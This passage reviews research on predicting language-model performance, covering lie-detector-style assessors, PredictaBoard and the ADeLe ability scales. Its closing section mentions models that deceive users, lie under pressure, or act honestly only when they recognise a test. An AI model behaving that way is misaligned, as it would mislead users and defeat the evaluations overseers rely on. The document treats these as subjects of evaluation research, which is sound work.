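The authors found what they call moderate evidence of a difference for models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer. The *p-value* is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. After a correction for running 11 tests, it was between 0.06 and 0.09 for these four families, above the customary threshold of 0.05. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and there was little or none for the other five families.

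The questions that the classifier got right may also just be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt this, because only some models showed the pattern. But they point out that many families had only two models, tested on just five benchmarks, which makes a small effect hard to detect. The lack of a pattern in those families is therefore weak evidence against this explanation.

A shared preference for one answer could produce the same result. If the classifier usually predicts "yes", most of the questions it gets right will have the answer "yes". A language model that also tends to answer "yes" will do better on those questions, even if it doesn't use the clues.

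A better test would change the clue without changing the reasoning the question requires. Niven and Kao did something similar in 2019 with BERT, an early language model that had learned to pick answers based on words such as "not". They altered the questions so that these words no longer helped, and models did badly on the altered versions. Pacchiardi and his coauthors ran no such experiment and say their evidence is not conclusive. If models do rely on clues, an assessor trained on the benchmark will overestimate how often they correctly answer questions that lack them.

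### Refusing the questions a model is likely to fail

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well one can predict which questions a language model will get right. It scores the model together with an assessor. The user chooses an error tolerance, such as 5%, and the assessor rejects the questions the model seems most likely to fail until the error rate on the rest is within that tolerance. The score is the share of questions rejected, so lower is better.

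Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its assessor rejects 25 questions, including 17 of the 20 the model would get wrong. That leaves three errors in 75 questions, an error rate of 4%. Model B answers 90 correctly, but its assessor can't tell the ten failures from the rest, so its rejections are effectively random. The error rate would stay at about 10% whether it rejected 25 questions or 50. A user who can accept at most 5% errors is better off with model A, although it is less accurate.

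The ranking depends on the error rate the user will tolerate. If the user can accept 10% errors, model B can answer every question, while model A's assessor must reject at least 12. The score is therefore more informative than the AUC for someone deciding whether to use a system, because the AUC doesn't show how many questions the assessor would have to reject.

The score has three weaknesses. A high rejection rate may mean that the model's failures are erratic or that the assessor is poor, and the only way to find out which is to try other assessors on the same model. The rejection rate also counts all questions equally, although the rejected ones may be those for which the user most needs help. As with the lie detector, a cut-off chosen on one set of questions may not work for another.

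Pacchiardi and colleagues tried the benchmark on leading models of the time with baseline assessors, and describe these experiments as illustrative. They want other researchers to build better assessors and more predictable models. They also call for evaluators to measure predictability alongside performance, whereas *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls for putting predictability first.

### Questioning a model about its answer

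Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use a method much like Pacchiardi's lie detector to predict whether a model's answer is right. Pacchiardi was not involved, but they describe the lie detector as perhaps the most closely related work. After the model answers, they ask it roughly 50 yes/no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. A linear classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, uses the probability of a "yes" to each question to predict whether the answer is right. On benchmarks with fixed options, it also uses the probability the model gave each option.

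Unlike the hundred-question assessor, this method needs the model to answer each question first, but it can pick up signs of uncertainty that are not visible in the question. The table shows its AUC on three sizes of Llama 3 and on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.89 to 0.96 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
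| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.72 to 0.96 | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | not reported | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Code Contests (programming) | not reported | 0.68 to 0.79 |

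The method works best on Llama 3, whose weights are public, and much less well on the commercial models it is intended for, which hide their internals. In three of the four tests that Sam and colleagues ran with the OpenAI models on Natural Questions and SQuAD, it did slightly worse than a simpler black-box method, asking the same question several times and checking how much the answers agreed. The follow-up questions did best in all four tests on mathematics and programming, in some cases by a wide margin. They were of little use on WinoGrande with any model.

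For models whose probability of a "yes" is not available, Sam and colleagues estimated it by sampling many replies, as Pacchiardi and his coauthors had suggested for the lie detector. This lowered the AUC by less than 0.02 in a test with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval. But the AUC there was only 0.59 to begin with, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

In another experiment, they replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated pieces of text. The predictions were generally worse but still informative. This fits the lie detector's success with nonsense questions, although this experiment didn't involve lying.

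The method lost some accuracy on unfamiliar data, but less than the results on KindsOfReasoning would suggest. With the largest Llama 3, a classifier trained on SQuAD had an AUC of 0.90 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.95 for one trained on Natural Questions itself. A classifier trained on Natural Questions had an AUC of 0.79 on SQuAD, compared with 0.89 for one trained on SQuAD, and a single question about the model's confidence in its answer did nearly as well, at 0.78. A classifier trained on the smallest Llama 3 reached 0.84 on the next size up. These are easier tests than holding out all of arithmetic or all causal reasoning, because both datasets consist of factual questions with short answers, and the models belong to one family. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

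## Rating tasks and models on common ability scales

The hundred-question assessor often failed on unfamiliar subjects, perhaps because its description of a question reflected the topic more than the difficulty. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) rates each question by the abilities and knowledge it requires. It then estimates a model's abilities on the same scales, so that the two can be compared. The paper calls its set of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and others use the name for the whole method.

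Pacchiardi is the second of 26 authors, after Lexin Zhou of Princeton. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia are the corresponding authors. Five authors, not including Pacchiardi, rated questions by hand to check the method.

### Eighteen scales and one automatic rater

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question with ten easy sums is more likely to be answered wrongly than a question with one, although each sum needs the same arithmetic. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, from 0 if the question gives it away to 100 for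 a good open-ended question, with multiple-choice questions in between.

Each of the 18 scales has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. A level is meant to represent the same difficulty on every scale, so it is based on how many people could answer the question. A question is at level 2 if a random group of 100 people would almost always include someone who gets it right, and at level 3 if it takes a group of 1,000. (The paper defines the level as the *highest* number that meets this condition, but it must mean the lowest, since a larger group is always more likely to include someone who can answer.) On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate study.

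This was a rule of thumb, and the authors did not test it on people. They leave calibration to future work, so level 3 in social understanding may be more or less rare than level 3 in chemistry. They call these *ratio scales*, meaning that level 4 is twice level 2. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in mental testing dispute such claims. Critics point out that a scale can be stretched or squeezed without changing the order of its levels and still fit the test results equally well.

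The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of which were presented at AI conferences in 2024. GPT-4o rated 16,108 of them on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. The March 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues has the same totals but calls the eleven general abilities "primordial" instead of "elemental", the term used in the *Nature* version.

The authors started with 21,996 questions and removed those that GPT-4o considered ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked. They later removed about 12% of the remainder because two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right. A researcher who reviewed 50 of the questions GPT-4o had flagged for a wrong answer key agreed with it on 32% and was unsure about 62%, so the filtering probably removed some good questions too. The results therefore apply to clear questions with checkable answers, which are likely to be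 more predictable than many that users ask.

To check the ratings, the five human raters scored 50 questions on each scale, with three people per question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. The index of agreement equals 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones, and values above 0.7 usually count as good. The humans averaged 0.83 before their meeting, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the human consensus. By the usual formula, two raters who always differed by one level on a six-level scale would score about 0.83. GPT-4o was therefore typically within about a level of the humans. That is adequate for averages over thousands of questions but imprecise for a single question close to a model's limit.

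### Reading an ability from a curve

To measure an ability, the researchers plot a model's success rate at each level of demand for that ability. They use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, because otherwise a model might fail a logic question because it doesn't know enough chemistry. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Its scores on all 18 abilities form its ability profile.

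The method's main advantage over a benchmark score is that a model's ability doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay the same because its success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change.

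The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Their profiles look plausible. Larger models had more knowledge, and models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding people. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest.

It is less clear that each number measures a separate ability. A demand level describes a question, and the authors count two scales as distinct if they can imagine tasks that rate high on one and low on the other. In the actual questions, though, several demands tend to rise together. A question at level 1 for logic can't exceed level 1 on any other scale, while a question at level 5 for logic can also be at level 5 on all the others. The falling curve for logic may therefore partly reflect other demands.

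This also weakens a central claim of the paper, that abilities don't depend on which other tasks are in the test. Zhou and colleagues concede in the supplement that their way of selecting questions makes the results depend on how demands are correlated in the test set. Adding questions with a different mix of demands could therefore change an ability, though copying existing questions would not. Abilities still don't depend on which other models are tested, which is an improvement on methods that estimate difficulty from a group of models.

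Spatial reasoning is the weakest scale. It was the only one where a higher rating did not go with more failures among questions on which that scale was the highest demand, or tied for highest. The authors attribute this to the benchmarks having few demanding spatial questions. A model's spatial ability score means little until more of these questions are added.

The paper also offers causal explanations. For example, it claims that one model would still do well on easy school mathematics if its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3. This is a reasonable inference from the curves, but nobody tested it by lowering the model's ability.

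### Following one question to a prediction

One rated question, about a 58-year-old man, got a 5 for applied-science knowledge, a 4 for natural-science knowledge, and 3s for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and unusualness. The other 13 ratings were between 0 and 2.

The supplement describes a simple rule for turning ratings into a prediction. For each scale, subtract the question's demand *d* from the model's ability *a*, and convert the difference to a probability with the same formula as in the lie detector:

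p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

For Llama-3.1-405B on natural science, the difference is 4.3 − 4 = 0.3, so p is 0.57. If, for simplicity, its other 17 abilities are also 4.3, p is 0.33 for applied science, 0.79 for the three demands at level 3, and above 0.9 for the rest. If the question has four options, there is also a guessing term of 0.25. One version of the rule takes the geometric mean of all 19 numbers (the 19th root of their product), which gives a prediction of 0.79.

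That seems too high for a model with a one-in-three chance of meeting the hardest demand. The many easy demands pull the average up, but being good at arithmetic doesn't make up for a lack of medical knowledge. For questions that are impossible to guess, the rule's prediction is too low. Their guessing term is 0, which makes the product 0, so the rule predicts certain failure. A compromise between the geometric and the ordinary mean worked best, with an average AUC of 0.76, but its probabilities were still off by about 11 percentage points on average.

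The main assessor is a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees that sort questions by their ratings, for example by whether the applied science rating is above 3. It does not use the ability profile. Each model has its own forest, trained on that model's right and wrong answers. A forest can learn that one very high demand is enough to make a model fail.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a 2026 web page about the study, conflates the two methods. It says that comparing a model's profile with a task's demands predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The *Nature* paper reports an AUC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, but that result is for the random forest on familiar kinds of task. An AUC of 0.88 also does not mean that 88% of predictions are right.

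Even correct ratings don't explain every outcome. For example, one question asks which osteopathic technique suits a woman whose breast cancer has spread to her bones. The human raters and GPT-4o both gave it a 5 for applied science, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. It may have guessed from the ten options or seen the question in training.

### What the benchmarks measured

The ratings can also be used to check the benchmarks. A good test of logic should include easy and hard logic problems and demand little else. Zhou and colleagues required an average level of at least 2 on whatever a benchmark claims to measure, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at least 1, and an average below 2 on every unrelated scale. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria.

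TimeQA and TempReason are meant to test reasoning about time, but everyday knowledge was the only demand that was both high and varied enough. On MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, the only such demand was the ability to scan a text for information. GPT-4o scored above 95% on five of the 20 benchmarks, so those five leave little room to tell strong models apart.

The authors chose the thresholds themselves, and a benchmark can fail them for a good reason. A test of only very hard logic problems would have too little spread, yet it could be useful for comparing the best models. The authors also had to translate each benchmark's stated aim into their own scales. They counted reasoning about time as quantitative and logical reasoning, and the makers of tests of reasoning about time might not agree.

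The ratings are more convincing when they explain scores that seem to conflict. One DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question has a quantitative demand of about 2, while the hard OlymMATH questions reach 4 or 5 on some scales, so whether the model "can reason" depends on the level of demand.

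### How well the ratings predict

Pacchiardi and his coauthors tested their assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives average AUCs across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. All the assessors in the table use random forests. The last row is based on GPT-4o's ratings of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

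| Ratings given to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19, by GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All 19, by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All 19, by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Unusualness, amount of work and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

(The supplement's captions for the last row swap new tasks and new benchmarks, judging by the scores they give for comparison.)

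The authors compared the full set of ratings with two black-box assessors that work from the text of the question. One was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to predict success, which did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79. The other used GloVe, an older kind of word embedding, and reached 0.74 on new tasks. Both fell further behind on new benchmarks. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities, off by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Training on the ratings took about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics card for the Llama assessor, though a language model must first rate every question.

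This is better than the hundred-question assessor's performance on unfamiliar subjects, but the scores are not directly comparable because the two studies used different questions and models.

The results don't depend heavily on which model rates the questions. DeepSeek-V3's ratings worked almost as well as GPT-4o's, and those of the much smaller Llama model were moderately worse. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models whichever of the three did the rating, so its predictability is probably not due to its having rated the questions itself. Data cleaning may have contributed, since it removed questions on which GPT-4o's answers were hard to grade.

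A more serious challenge is that a single difficulty rating reaches 0.70 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for all 19 ratings (last row of the table). The supplement describes the advantage over such baselines as large, which is true on familiar tasks. But on new benchmarks, most of the predictive power seems to come from knowing roughly how hard a question is. The separate scales may still help explain *why* a model fails, which a single number can't do.

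### Newer models and agents

For the strongest models, the separate scales added almost nothing on new benchmarks. Predictions for OpenAI's o1 had an AUC of 0.67 with both DeepSeek-V3's full set of ratings and its single difficulty rating. For o1-mini and the two largest DeepSeek models, the two methods differed by about 0.01 or less. All four are reasoning models, which have since become standard.

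Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop on unfamiliar benchmarks to their 63 tasks, which cover too few combinations of demands and include too few very hard questions. The best models often succeed even at level 5, so their curves have to extend past the last real data point. To extend them, the researchers assume that every model's success falls to zero by level 20, and some abilities come out well above 5 as a result. A stronger model would succeed on even more of the level 5 questions, so its estimated ability would depend still more on that assumption.

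All 15 models in the *Nature* paper date from January 2025 or earlier. According to Microsoft's page, GPT-5 also shows gains in reasoning, but it is not among the 15 models and the page gives no scores for it. The authors expect to add levels above 5 while keeping the existing ones, so that old and new results stay comparable.

They did not test agents either. They chose questions with short answers that a language model could check, and they acknowledge that agents may need more advanced grading. The method would also need a way to rate a task whose demands change as the agent works. An agent that makes a mistake early may face a harder problem than the one it was given, and a rating made beforehand would not reflect this. The scale for amount of work covers only part of the difficulty.

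### From abilities to propensities

An ability profile describes what a model can do, but not what it tends to do, which researchers call its *propensities*. A model may be able to deceive users but rarely do so. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a co-author of the *Nature* paper calls the extension to propensities particularly exciting and thinks it could help test whether a model has the intended goals and whether people can keep it under control. The co-author discloses being a secondary author of the paper and warns of likely bias. The paper also encourages others to write rubrics for propensities, but reports no results on them.

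The lie-detection scenarios suggest how such a scale could work. Researchers could rate each scenario by how much pressure it puts on a model to lie, from answering a casual question to playing a salesperson about to miss a quota, and plot how often the model lies at each level. The curve would show the level at which the model lies half the time.

Measuring tendencies such as honesty or caution would be harder than measuring an ability. A model that solves a difficult problem has shown that it can, but it may stay honest in a test only because it recognised the test. A scale for caution would also need a target somewhere in the middle, because a model can be too cautious or too reckless, whereas more skill at logic is never a disadvantage on a logic problem.
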